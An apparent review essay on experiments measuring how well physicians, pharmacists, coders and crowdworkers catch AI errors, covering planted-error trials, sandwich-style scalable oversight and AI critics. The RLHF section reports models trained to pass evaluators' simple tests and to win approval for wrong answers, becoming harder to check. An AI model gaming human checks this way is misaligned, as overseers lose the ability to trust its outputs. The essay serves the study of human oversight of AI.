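A planted error has to be subtle enough to test reviewers, but they must be able to find it from the material they have. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the registry entry for a trial described below, specifies "subtle yet clinically significant errors" that trained doctors should be able to identify. Investigators can check whether an error is findable by telling a few experts that the document contains one and asking them to find it. If the experts can't, a reviewer's failure to find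 it isn't evidence that the reviewer deferred to the AI.

Errors also differ in how much harm they could do. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians tried software that listens to a visit and drafts the note. They looked for accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, bias and hallucinations (statements the AI made up), and rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could cause if left uncorrected. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) proposes a classification of errors in AI-written medical summaries. Reviewers can't grade errors they miss. If the errors are planted, a panel can grade them all beforehand, and the investigators can then report a catch rate for each grade.

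Studies also differ in what they count as detection.

| Definition | What counts as a catch | What can distort the count |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | The reviewer marks the passage as wrong | The reviewer may also mark many correct passages |
| Corrected | The final text no longer contains the error | The reviewer may have cut the sentence for brevity without noticing the error |
| Not acted on | The reviewer's own decision is right | The reviewer may never have read the AI's advice |

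Suppose 30 of 100 reviewers notice an error and fix it, 10 notice it but leave it in, and 5 miss it but delete the sentence because it is too long. The catch rate is 40% if it counts reviewers who noticed the error and 35% if it counts those who removed it.

An AI's answer and its explanation can also be wrong independently. *Integrating AI into clinical education* (2025) tested whether 142 trainee general practitioners could detect hallucinations from GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024. Some responses had a right answer and a flawed explanation, some had a wrong answer and a correct explanation, and some had both wrong. Scoring only the final answer would miss the mistake of a trainee who accepted a right answer for a false reason.

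### Flawed advice for physicians trained in AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is the preprint of a randomised trial that *NEJM AI* published in April 2026. In the trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes (short written cases). All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary reference sources. For half the physicians, the investigators put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three vignettes. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in.

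| | No planted errors | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

In the trial's plan, recorded in AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the reasoning score includes up to two points for the top diagnosis and further points for plausible alternatives, evidence for and against them, and next steps. A physician who adopts the AI's wrong diagnosis can therefore still earn points elsewhere, so the top diagnosis measures deference more directly.

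These averages understate the effect of a flawed recommendation because only three of the flawed group's six vignettes contained one. If that group matched the other group's 90.5% accuracy on its three clean vignettes, its overall average of 76.1% implies about 62% accuracy on the flawed ones, a gap of about 29 points. The gap would be smaller if some physicians noticed an error, stopped trusting the AI, and then did worse on the clean vignettes as well.

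Consulting the AI was also optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group did so. The trial's results include the other 30%, whom the planted errors could not have misled. If their answers were unaffected, the gap among physicians who consulted the AI would be about 29 / 0.7 = 41 points. That estimate is closer to the effect of reading a flawed recommendation, but the 29-point gap is the right figure for predicting what happens when a hospital offers such a tool.

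Neither figure isolates the harm of wrong advice, because no group worked without AI. The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues had the same limitation. The preprint concludes that flawed recommendations "significantly degrade" diagnostic performance, but it compares physicians who had flawed recommendations with physicians who had good ones. The trial does show that the content of the AI's recommendations strongly influenced these physicians.

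The reported precision is also questionable. The interval for the top diagnosis extends 8.3 points either way, slightly less than the reported standard deviations would give for 264 independent answers. But those answers came from 44 people, and only three vignettes contained planted errors. Adjusting for the difficulty of each vignette could explain some of the narrowness. Even so, another three errors might have given quite a different result.

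### The same case with right and wrong advice

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, asked 20 radiology residents to assess 15 invented breast-imaging cases. A language model wrote each case as a text report to match a diagnosis that two radiologists had specified. Each report came with an AI estimate of cancer risk and a sentence interpreting it. The investigators made a second version of every case with an estimate that was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. Each resident saw only one version of each case, and about half of the estimates they saw were wrong.

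| Residents choosing the right next step | Estimate right | Estimate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced | 90.7% | 89.3% |

This experiment showed the same cases with right and wrong advice, unlike the mammography experiment, so case difficulty can't explain the 32-point gap among early-stage residents. The gap must come from the AI's estimates or from chance differences between the people who saw each version. On malignant cases, these residents' accuracy fell from 92% to 48%.

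There was again no group without AI, so the 32 points combine the help from right estimates with the harm from wrong ones. For the advanced residents, the gap was 1.4 points. If right estimates do not hurt and wrong ones do not help, a gap this close to zero means that neither had much effect. But each of the two percentages comes from 75 answers by ten people, and even if those answers were independent, the data would be compatible with a gap of 11 points.

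The residents also rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. Early-stage residents gave right estimates a median of 4 and wrong ones a median of 3, so they had some sense that the wrong ones were worse. They still chose the wrong next step in more than half of the cases with wrong estimates. Counting expressions of doubt as detection would have overstated how well they reviewed the estimates.

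The cases were probably easier than real ones in one respect, because the residents read the findings in words and did not have to spot them on an image. The model had also written those findings to fit a chosen diagnosis.

In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomised 111 medical students and compared misleading and correct AI explanations with no explanation. Misleading explanations significantly reduced diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it. This is evidence that misleading text can leave readers, at least novices, less accurate than they would be with no explanation.

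### Advice that the physicians never saw

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro measured the effect of wrong advice without planting any. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with a simulated patient. In 140 of them, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the other 120, it ran in the background and showed the physician nothing. The investigators could therefore identify the consultations in each group in which the AI was wrong.

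When physicians could see the AI's wrong advice, their first diagnosis matched its error in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the wrong advice was hidden, their diagnosis still matched the error in 19 of 47 (40%), because physicians and the AI often made the same mistake independently. Without the hidden-advice comparison, a reader might have attributed all 29 errors to the AI's influence. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points (interval −2.7 to 36.8), which Cusacovich and colleagues describe as a possible sign of overreliance that is not statistically conclusive.

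Their published counts also allow a rough estimate of both effects of the advice on the accuracy of the first diagnosis. The estimate assumes that the AI was right in every consultation where they did not class it as wrong, and that when the AI was right, a correct first diagnosis always matched the AI's.

| First diagnosis correct | AI hidden | AI visible | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 14 of 47 (30%) | 6 of 51 (12%) | −18 points |
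| AI right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) | +18 points |

A simple 95% interval for the loss runs from about 2 to 34 points, but it doesn't account for each physician contributing 20 consultations. The two effects are about equal in size, and the AI was right more often than wrong, so first diagnoses were still slightly more accurate overall with the AI (56%) than without it (51%).

The cases where the AI was wrong may differ between the conditions, which weakens the comparison. The AI worked from the conversation, and physicians who saw its suggestions may have asked different questions, which could have changed its later suggestions. Cusacovich and colleagues also found that accuracy was 7.7 points lower with the AI on the easiest quarter of cases, but this is weak evidence of deference. They defined the easiest cases as those on which unassisted physicians had done best in the same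 data. Some of those physicians were lucky, so the AI group would probably have looked worse on these cases even if the AI had no effect.

### Prescriptions and replies to patients

In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), pharmacists appear to have caught most of the AI's errors. Two junior pharmacists in Shanghai reviewed 213 real prescriptions, 62 of which senior colleagues had judged inappropriate. For each prescription, one pharmacist worked alone and the other saw the AI's alerts, and they swapped roles after two weeks. Neither pharmacist saw the same prescription twice, so memory could not affect the results.

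| | Pharmacist alone | AI alone | Pharmacist with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad prescriptions identified, of 62 | 34 | 62 | 61 |
| Good prescriptions passed, of 151 | 142 | 136 | 146 |
| Overall accuracy | 82.6% | 93.0% | 97.2% |

The AI's 15 errors were all false alarms. With its help, the pharmacists rejected five good prescriptions, so they must have dismissed at least ten of the 15 false alarms, a catch rate of at least 67%. They wrongly dismissed one correct alert. The pharmacists and the AI together did better than either did alone, unlike most of the human-AI combinations analyzed by Vaccaro and colleagues.

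However, the AI missed nothing, so the study could not test for omission errors. A pharmacist who stopped reading prescriptions that had no alert would have been just as accurate. Average review time fell from 2.33 to 1.12 minutes, which would be worrying if some of the time saved would otherwise have gone into looking for problems the AI had missed. The sample also contained no clinically significant drug interactions or confirmed contraindications, so the study could not show whether the AI would have found those. Only two pharmacists took part, so the results are weak evidence about pharmacists in general.

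The study also does not isolate the effect of wrong advice. The results do not show how often the unaided pharmacists passed the 15 prescriptions that set off false alarms. The AI's advice on ten of the 213 prescriptions contained at least one false assertion, but the scoring covered only whether a prescription was acceptable, so a pharmacist who rejected a bad prescription for a reason the AI had invented would have been counted as a success.

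Doctors who edit AI-drafted messages seem to catch far fewer errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians answered 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. The study measured correction by checking whether the errors remained in the physicians' final replies. On average, physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician fixed all four. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use.

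For each of the four faulty drafts, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the error. The average was also about 13, so the four errors must have been about equally hard to catch, and the low catch rate is not due to one or two especially well-hidden ones.

Biro and colleagues' experiment does not isolate the effect of wrong advice either, because no physician wrote replies from scratch. When a draft omits a warning, the relevant baseline is how often physicians would include that warning without a draft. If busy physicians would forget it half the time, the draft accounts for only some of the omissions.

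*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI drafts and reports that they commonly measured message length and edit distance, which is how much of the text the clinician changed. Edit distance cannot substitute for a catch rate, because a clinician could correct "5 mg" to "50 mg" by adding one zero, or rewrite every sentence in a warmer tone and leave the wrong dose.

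How often clinicians use the drafts affects how many errors reach patients. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 clinicians in a Dutch-speaking setting sent 919 messages over 16 weeks. They started from the AI's draft in 58% of cases, and 43% of those replies used more than a tenth of the suggested text, so about a quarter of all messages contained a substantial part of a draft. Even if clinicians miss two thirds of the errors in drafts they edit, the errors in drafts they discard don't reach patients.

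### What happens when reviewers know there are errors

Junior clinicians caught an even smaller share of errors in a study that *npj Digital Medicine* published in September 2026. In simulated encounters, they detected 15.8% of the hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o, according to *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026). Thirteen percent of the clinicians found none, and detection did not improve as the clinical stakes rose.

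The 13% of clinicians who found no hallucinations could have been checking but unlucky. If every clinician faced 12 hallucinations and had the same 15.8% chance of spotting each, about 13% would find none (0.842^12 ≈ 0.13). If each had faced many more hallucinations, the same figure would suggest that some clinicians were much less vigilant than others.

The finding about stakes is more troubling. A doctor who can check only six of 30 claims should choose those where an error would be dangerous, so the catch rate should be higher for dangerous errors. If it is not, clinicians either did not prioritise this way or could not recognise the errors when they looked. An organisation that tolerates a low average catch rate therefore cannot assume that its reviewers will notice the serious errors.

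Ashoo does not say whether anyone had told the clinicians to expect hallucinations, which affects how to interpret the 15.8%. If they had been told to look for errors, the figure would measure how well they could find them, and the rate in ordinary work would probably be lower. If they had not, the figure would be closer to the rate in their everyday work, and a warning might raise it considerably.

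As in the earlier signal detection example, a higher catch rate after a warning may only mean that reviewers object to more sentences. They may also check more claims against the record, which would be a real improvement. A study of warnings therefore needs to count how many correct claims reviewers reject. In a document with 29 correct claims, a rise in the false rejection rate from 2% to 8% means that reviewers wrongly reject 2.3 claims on average instead of 0.6.

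*Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that warnings reduce how much people adopt an AI's bias. Its participants classified tissue samples for invented diseases, so they had no medical knowledge to rely on. The result may not apply to clinicians reviewing a patient's record, who can draw on their medical knowledge.

Even unwarned participants may work out from the number of errors that they are being tested. Four of Biro and colleagues' 18 drafts contained errors, as did half of the recommendations available to the flawed-recommendation group in Pakistan. Investigators can add more correct documents. They can also report the catch rate for each reviewer's first error separately, since the response to that error is closest to how the reviewer behaves when nothing seems wrong.

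### Do training and reference sources protect reviewers?

In the *NEJM AI* trial, flawed AI advice affected physicians' diagnoses even though all of them had AI literacy training and access to standard medical resources. Ashoo writes that the training and resources made no difference to automation bias, but the trial can't show this because it had no comparison group without them. Physicians without the training might have done no worse or much worse.

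To measure the benefit of training, investigators would need four groups: trained and untrained physicians, each with clean or flawed advice. If flawed advice lowered accuracy by 40 points among untrained physicians and by 29 among trained ones, the course would have prevented 11 points of the loss. Such a trial would have to be large. With 22 physicians in each group and the same precision as in Pakistan, the margin of error for the difference between the two losses in the average reasoning score would be about ±8 points over all six vignettes. For the flawed vignettes alone, it would be roughly ±16, too wide to detect an 11-point benefit reliably.

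Other studies of training have the same gap. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* was a randomised trial, but all 60 physicians had AI training. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) gave second-year medical students a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations before they worked with a chatbot. Cusacovich and colleagues cite evidence that physicians may gain more from language models after structured training. Such gains would not necessarily mean that training helps physicians catch errors, because a physician who learns to ask better questions will mostly benefit when the AI is right.

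A course about AI probably gives physicians only modest protection against its errors. It can teach them that language models make mistakes and make them more willing to disagree, but it doesn't teach them the right diagnosis. The advanced radiology residents, whose choices barely changed when the AI's estimate was wrong, had completed a rotation in breast imaging, and the early-stage residents had not. The groups also differed in seniority, so the rotation may not be what protected the advanced residents. Still, knowledge of the subject is a plausible explanation, and it would also explain why training in how language models work is not enough.

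Reference sources probably help most when a reviewer can settle the question by looking something up. In the prescription study, every alert linked to the relevant text from the drug's package insert, and the pharmacists dismissed most false alarms. Liu and colleagues did not test alerts without that text, so we don't know how much it helped. A diagnosis is harder to verify. Ashoo points out that an AI can cite real studies, describe each accurately, and still draw the wrong conclusion for a particular patient. To catch that, the physician may have to reconstruct the whole argument, which takes up much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

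## Experiments on people checking AI answers and code

A radiologist can read a mammogram without AI, but someone who asks a language model for a program may be unable to write one. Reviewers who could not have done the work themselves would score poorly without AI, so they will miss many errors even if they never defer to it.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* shows that the baseline can be low. On its main test set, which included reading comprehension and graduate-level science, the model was right on 68.9% of items, and the majority answer of several online participants was right on 49.9%. The participants were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items, or about 29% of the 31.1% that the model got wrong. If the same people saw the model's answers and caught 20% of its errors, seeing the answers would have lowered the share they got right by only 9 percentage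 points. They would miss the other 71% either way because they don't know the answers.

### The sandwich design

In 2021 Cotra proposed a way to study people who supervise a system more capable than they are. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) developed the proposal and ran a first experiment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. The design "sandwiches" the model's ability between that of non-experts, who can't do the task reliably, and experts, who can. The model has much of the knowledge the task requires but often gives wrong answers.

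The non-experts work with the model however they like, without help from the experts or anything the experts have written. They stop when they are convinced they are getting reliable results. The experts then check those results, and the investigators measure how far the results fall short of what expert supervision would have achieved. The non-experts are in roughly the position of people supervising a future system that outperforms every expert, except that here the experts can find their mistakes.

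Bowman and colleagues simplified this design. They used existing answer keys instead of experts, and participants could chat with the model but not retrain it. Five participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions. Another five answered 100 questions about long stories from the QuALITY test, with a limit of five minutes per question. That is too little time to read a 5,000-word story, so they had to rely on the model to find the relevant passages.

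| Accuracy | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

With the model's help, people closed 55% of the gap to the experts on exam questions and 63% on stories. They also did better than the model alone, so they must have rejected some of its wrong answers. But the experiment doesn't give a catch rate, because a conversation has no single output to accept or reject. Participants often asked about each answer option separately, clearing the chat between questions to see whether the model contradicted itself.

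The participants' confidence rose more than their accuracy. Using the model raised their average confidence on the exam questions from 54% to 80%. On 84 questions, the group's combined answer had the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible but false claims that they didn't know enough to check.

Two features of the experiment make the results look better than they would in real supervision. Participants learned the right answer after each question, so they could find out which ways of questioning the model worked. The investigators also excluded the best participant in each group, who had scored 84% or 89% alone and so hardly counted as a non-expert. Excluding them makes it harder to notice cases where the model's help is useless.

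*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the sandwich design to people who describe software in ordinary language and leave the programming to AI. It compares the results of non-expert and expert supervision. It does not judge complete software systems directly, because reviewing a large codebase takes a lot of expertise and faults in the code can hide whether the AI understood what the user wanted.

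### When experts cannot supply the answer

A sandwich experiment needs experts who know the right answers. Bowman and colleagues hope to find techniques that work without expert feedback, across many tasks and with increasingly capable models, and then to rely on them where no expert can check the result. No sandwich experiment can test whether the techniques still work there, so relying on them is an extrapolation.

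Experts can become unreliable checkers well before AI surpasses them. In *DeepFact* (2026), specialists with PhD-level expertise checked claims in long AI-written research reports. They had proposed the research questions, in fields where they had published, and had picked the reports they felt most confident about. They knew their full pay depended on passing hidden tests. They were right about only 60.8% of hidden claims with known answers. An answer key written by one such expert in limited time would contain many mistakes.

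AI errors are usually rare, so even a few mistakes in the answer key can badly distort a measured catch rate. Suppose the key is wrong on a random 5% of 1,000 claims, and a reviewer rejects every false claim and accepts every true one.

| AI error rate | False claims that the key marks false | True claims that the key marks false | Perfect reviewer's measured catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | 45 | 68% |
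| 1% | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |

When the AI's error rate is 1%, most of the claims that the answer key marks as false are true. Investigators can correct most of these mistakes by having other experts recheck every claim marked false, without telling them what the reviewers decided.

Careful checking takes a long time. For *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two annotators each went through records of 20 AI research runs, which contained about 8,800 actions and claims. One pass took 25 to 50 hours. Their agreement was 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and they settled disagreements by discussion. Agreement doesn't prove they were right, since two people who use the same sources and methods can make the same mistakes.

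Limiting reviewers' time or information is often easier than finding stronger experts. The answer key for QuALITY comes from people who had unlimited time to read each story, while reviewers in an experiment may get only a few minutes. For a program, a large set of automated tests that reviewers don't see can serve as the answer key. Investigators can then score the decisions of reviewers who know less than they would need to.

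### Training a model on human approval

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. If people sometimes approve wrong answers that seem right, training may make such answers more common.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether people catch AI errors on two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a story from the QuALITY dataset and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, recruited through a freelancing site, had three minutes to decide whether the chosen answer was right. In the other, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and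 could write and run their own tests. A program counted as correct if it passed all the official tests for its problem, which had 34 on average.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training | Change in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Stories, general preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
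| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

The share of correct outputs hardly changed, but the evaluators' catch rate on programs fell from 70% to 52%. On questions about stories, evaluators accepted more than half of the wrong answers after the model's training, which is worse than chance. However, some of these questions may have had a wrong option that would tempt people even without the model's argument.

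Approval alone would have suggested that the model had improved. It depends on three things:

approval = share correct × acceptance of correct outputs + share wrong × acceptance of wrong outputs

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct both before and after training, and evaluators accept 70% of the correct ones each time. If they accept 40% of the wrong answers before training and 65% after, approval rises from 55% to 67.5%. A developer who tracked only approval would report a 12.5-point gain even though the model is no more accurate.

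The acceptance rate after the model is trained isn't enough either, because the evaluators might have accepted just as many wrong outputs before. Comparing it with a different group's rate before training wouldn't solve this, because the groups might differ in skill. Wen and colleagues therefore compared each evaluator's errors on the two versions of the model, without revealing which version had produced an output. No evaluator saw the same question twice. They calculated the acceptance rate for wrong outputs using only questions that both versions got wrong, so that differences in which questions each version failed could not affect the result.

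Nine of the ten programming evaluators made more errors with the trained model's programs, even though they spent slightly longer on each program (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. During training, the model earned reward by passing a problem's two simplest tests, which imitated the few simple tests that evaluators tended to write. The resulting programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the evaluators wrote. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports that some professional developers also take test results as a guarantee of correct code.

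It is doubtful whether ordinary training would have the same effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reward models in the story task scored arguments without access to the story. The code also cut the stories so short during training that about 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The model could therefore learn to write convincing arguments but could hardly learn to answer correctly. With full stories, a newer base model and other changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

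Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluations. Their criticism therefore undermines the claim that standard RLHF makes models this misleading, but not the finding that evaluators accepted more of the trained model's wrong outputs.

### Reviewers with an AI critic

If people can't find errors on their own, another AI model might point them out. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4 at OpenAI to write critiques of code. They compared it with contractors who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review.

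In one set of programs, contractors had planted subtle bugs in ChatGPT's code and recorded their changes. The other set contained natural bugs that someone had noticed during ordinary rating work. Other contractors then judged the reviews without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They rated whether each review mentioned the known bug, missed any serious problem, or included a trivial complaint or an invented bug.

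The critic caught substantially more planted bugs than the contractors. McAleese and colleagues also tested contractors who started from the critic's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. On the natural bugs, these contractors' reviews were more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone. They contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints than unassisted contractors' reviews but fewer than the critic's, so the contractors removed only some of the critic's false comments. An invented bug can do harm if it leads a developer to change correct code.

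Critics make two kinds of mistakes, and investigators need to measure how reviewers respond to each. Suppose a critic finds 70 of 100 bugs and reviewers confirm all 70. Reviewers working alone would have found 12 of the other 30, but with the critic they find only three. The overall catch rate is high, at 73%, but the critic has made reviewers much worse at finding the bugs it misses. To detect this, a study needs an unaided group and separate results for the bugs the critic missed.

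McAleese and colleagues do not report those results. Contractors added comments less often than they kept or deleted the critic's comments, and their reviews were no more comprehensive than the critic's. They may have mostly left the search for bugs to the critic, or they may have had nothing to add. A developer surveyed for *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) worried that reviewers would assume an automated reviewer had already reported every problem, which would lead to omission errors.

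In another experiment, McAleese and colleagues showed contractors two solutions to a difficult competition problem, only one of which passed the tests. The contractors had 20 minutes to choose the right one and could not run the code. An early version of the critic did not help them significantly, because it couldn't find the bugs in these solutions either. Newer models would probably find more of the bugs, but reviewers would still need to be able to judge the models' comments.

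One result from the same paper shows how hard it is to measure catches without a reference standard. Contractors re-examined answers that someone had rated "flawless" but in which the critic claimed to find a problem. In 24% of cases, they said the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor checked "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. The fourfold difference may not reflect a fourfold increase in catches, because the 24% comes only from answers the critic had objected to, and contractors read its objection before deciding. If the objection persuaded them that a good answer was bad, the study would count that as a catch.

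*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written reviews of code. The reviews helped them find more minor issues but did not increase the number of serious issues they found, save them time or make them more confident. The reviews also changed which parts of the code they looked at. The tool would have seemed successful if the study had only counted the issues found. The result suggests testing AI reviewers with a fixed set of serious errors, since the number of minor problems in a program is almost unlimited.

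### Showing evidence without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested whether reviewers should see an AI assistant's verdict. Online participants judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate, and the researchers checked these judgments against labels from high-quality human raters. They used single sentences because good labels for whole responses were harder to get.

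The assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Separate groups saw different parts of this output, and one group worked without it. The main analysis covered 280 sentences on which the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower.

| What participants saw | Accuracy where the verdict was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the assistant | 71.3% | 61.5% |
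| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Those plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly below 61.5% |

Quotations helped by 8 points when the advice was right. When it was wrong, they had an effect of +2.5 points, which could easily be due to chance. Adding the reasoning and verdict increased the benefit of right advice to about 15 points but made the effect negative when the advice was wrong. A third approach, in which the assistant argued for both verdicts, neither helped nor hurt.

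This experiment measures the effect of wrong advice better than most because it had an unaided group and separate results for cases where the assistant was right and cases where it was wrong. But it doesn't show that people can resist misleading quotations, because the quotations may often have been accurate and relevant even when the assistant drew the wrong conclusion from them. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they classified cases by the final verdict, not by the quality of the evidence.

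The study also provides little evidence about confident errors, because the 280 sentences were those on which the assistant was least sure. The experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity* that showed people two candidate answers has the same limitation. Both studies reasonably focused on uncertain cases because an organisation with few reviewers would have them check those cases. Reviewers would then never see errors that the AI makes with high confidence.

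In a later round with people from the same pool, by then more experienced, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences was 82.7%, up from 75.1%. Quotations no longer improved accuracy on the difficult sentences, and the full output with verdict and confidence significantly reduced it. A company that tests a reviewing tool on newcomers may therefore need to repeat the test after a few months.

### Planted and naturally occurring errors

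Investigators know where a planted error is and why it is wrong, but planted errors may be easier or harder to catch than the errors an AI makes by itself. In one software study, McAleese and colleagues found that planted bugs were more severe than natural ones and harder to catch. But in another, *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) found that students were more likely to fix a planted bug than a natural one on their next attempt.

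The way each study obtained its bugs probably explains the difference. McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to plant bugs that an AI critic missed in at least one of three attempts, but used natural bugs that a person had already caught. Pădurean and colleagues had 917 students describe programming tasks to a model. If the model's code failed hidden tests, the students received it unchanged, with a natural bug. If it passed, the model produced up to five altered versions, and the platform showed the first that would run but fail the tests. The planted bugs were therefore small faults in nearly correct programs, whereas many natural bugs arose because the student had described the wrong task.

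Students saw which tests had failed, so the experiment measured how well they repaired bugs, not whether they would have noticed them. Its method of planting bugs would also work in a study of bug detection. The tests automatically confirm, within the limits of what they cover, that the original program works and the altered one doesn't.

Tests that use natural errors can give a misleadingly high catch rate if they include only errors that a person has already found. Suppose half of an AI's errors are easy and half are hard, and reviewers catch 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. The true catch rate is 45%. Out of 100 errors, one reviewer would find 40 easy ones and five hard ones. A second reviewer tested on only those 45 would catch about 72% of them. To avoid this, investigators have to find natural errors by means other than ordinary review, such as extensive automated tests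 or a much longer examination by experts.

The choice of planted errors can matter just as much. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on small programs that each contained one planted bug. Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a mistake in the rule for leap years, in every run. For bugs that required knowledge of a particular field, detection rates ranged from 0 to 100%. In all five reviews of a program with the wrong interpolation method, the AI reviewer objected to something else and declared the implementation correct. The test used AI reviewers, but the choice of planted errors could just as easily make human reviewers look very good or very bad.

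A good study would therefore use both natural and planted errors. The investigators could first collect natural errors and record their type, their severity and how often unaided reviewers find them. They could then plant a similar mix of errors and discard those that unaided reviewers find much more or less often than the natural ones. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to plant errors that resemble an AI's own. They also trained other models to tell altered code from unaltered code, to check that the alterations left no obvious traces. Small models struggled, which suggests that reviewers could not have spotted the planted bugs from superficial clues.

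## Experiments that vary confidence, timing and reliability

Reviewers who can handle uncertain cases, such as the ones Jain and colleagues used, may still miss an error when the AI reports 95% confidence. Such errors are rare, so investigators who want to study them have to set the stated confidence themselves.

### Crossing correctness with confidence

In a factorial experiment, investigators vary two or more things independently, so that every combination occurs. To isolate reviewers' deference to a system that is confident but wrong, they combine right and wrong answers with high, low or no stated confidence. Some reviewers see a wrong answer marked "95% confident" and others see the same answer marked "60% confident". The results might look like these invented ones.

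| Confidence shown | False rejection rate (AI right) | Catch rate (AI wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 50% |
| Low (60%) | 10% | 50% |
| High (95%) | 6% | 20% |

The catch rate falls only when the displayed confidence is high. The first row, with no confidence shown, is the baseline for the other two. If reviewers had caught only 20% of errors in that condition, the high confidence score would have done no harm, and the low one would have been a useful warning.

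The interaction is the difference between the effect of confidence on right answers and its effect on wrong ones. Here, raising the stated confidence from 60% to 95% improves reviewers' accuracy by 4 points when the AI is right and lowers it by 30 points when the AI is wrong. Reviewers who only became less willing to reject anything would show the same pattern, so the analyst should also calculate d′, which measures how well reviewers tell errors from correct answers. It falls from 1.28 to 0.71, so high confidence made these reviewers worse at telling the two apart. At 95% confidence, they caught 20% of errors and wrongly rejected 6% of correct answers. If only their threshold for rejecting had moved, they would have wrongly rejected about 2% at that catch rate.

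Suppose the same reviewers work with a well-calibrated AI, which is right 95% of the time when it reports 95% confidence and 60% of the time when it reports 60%. In 100 outputs at each level, it makes five errors at 95% confidence and 40 at 60%. The reviewers catch one of the five and 20 of the 40, or 47% of all the errors. They would have caught 50% if they hadn't seen the AI's confidence. But their overall accuracy rises from 81% to 82%, so the investigators would probably recommend showing the confidence figure.

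Five confident errors are too few for a useful separate analysis. They may also differ from the other 40 in how hard they are for people, so a low catch rate would not show that the stated confidence was the cause.

One solution is to simulate an overconfident AI. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes an assistant that shows a confidence between 50% and 95% but is right less often than this implies. Under its formula, when the assistant shows 95%, it is right only 80% of the time on average, so its errors are four times as common as they should be at that confidence. Experimenters can also present the same case with either true or false supporting evidence. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) compared true and false notes about the same operation in a program, although their subjects were language models.

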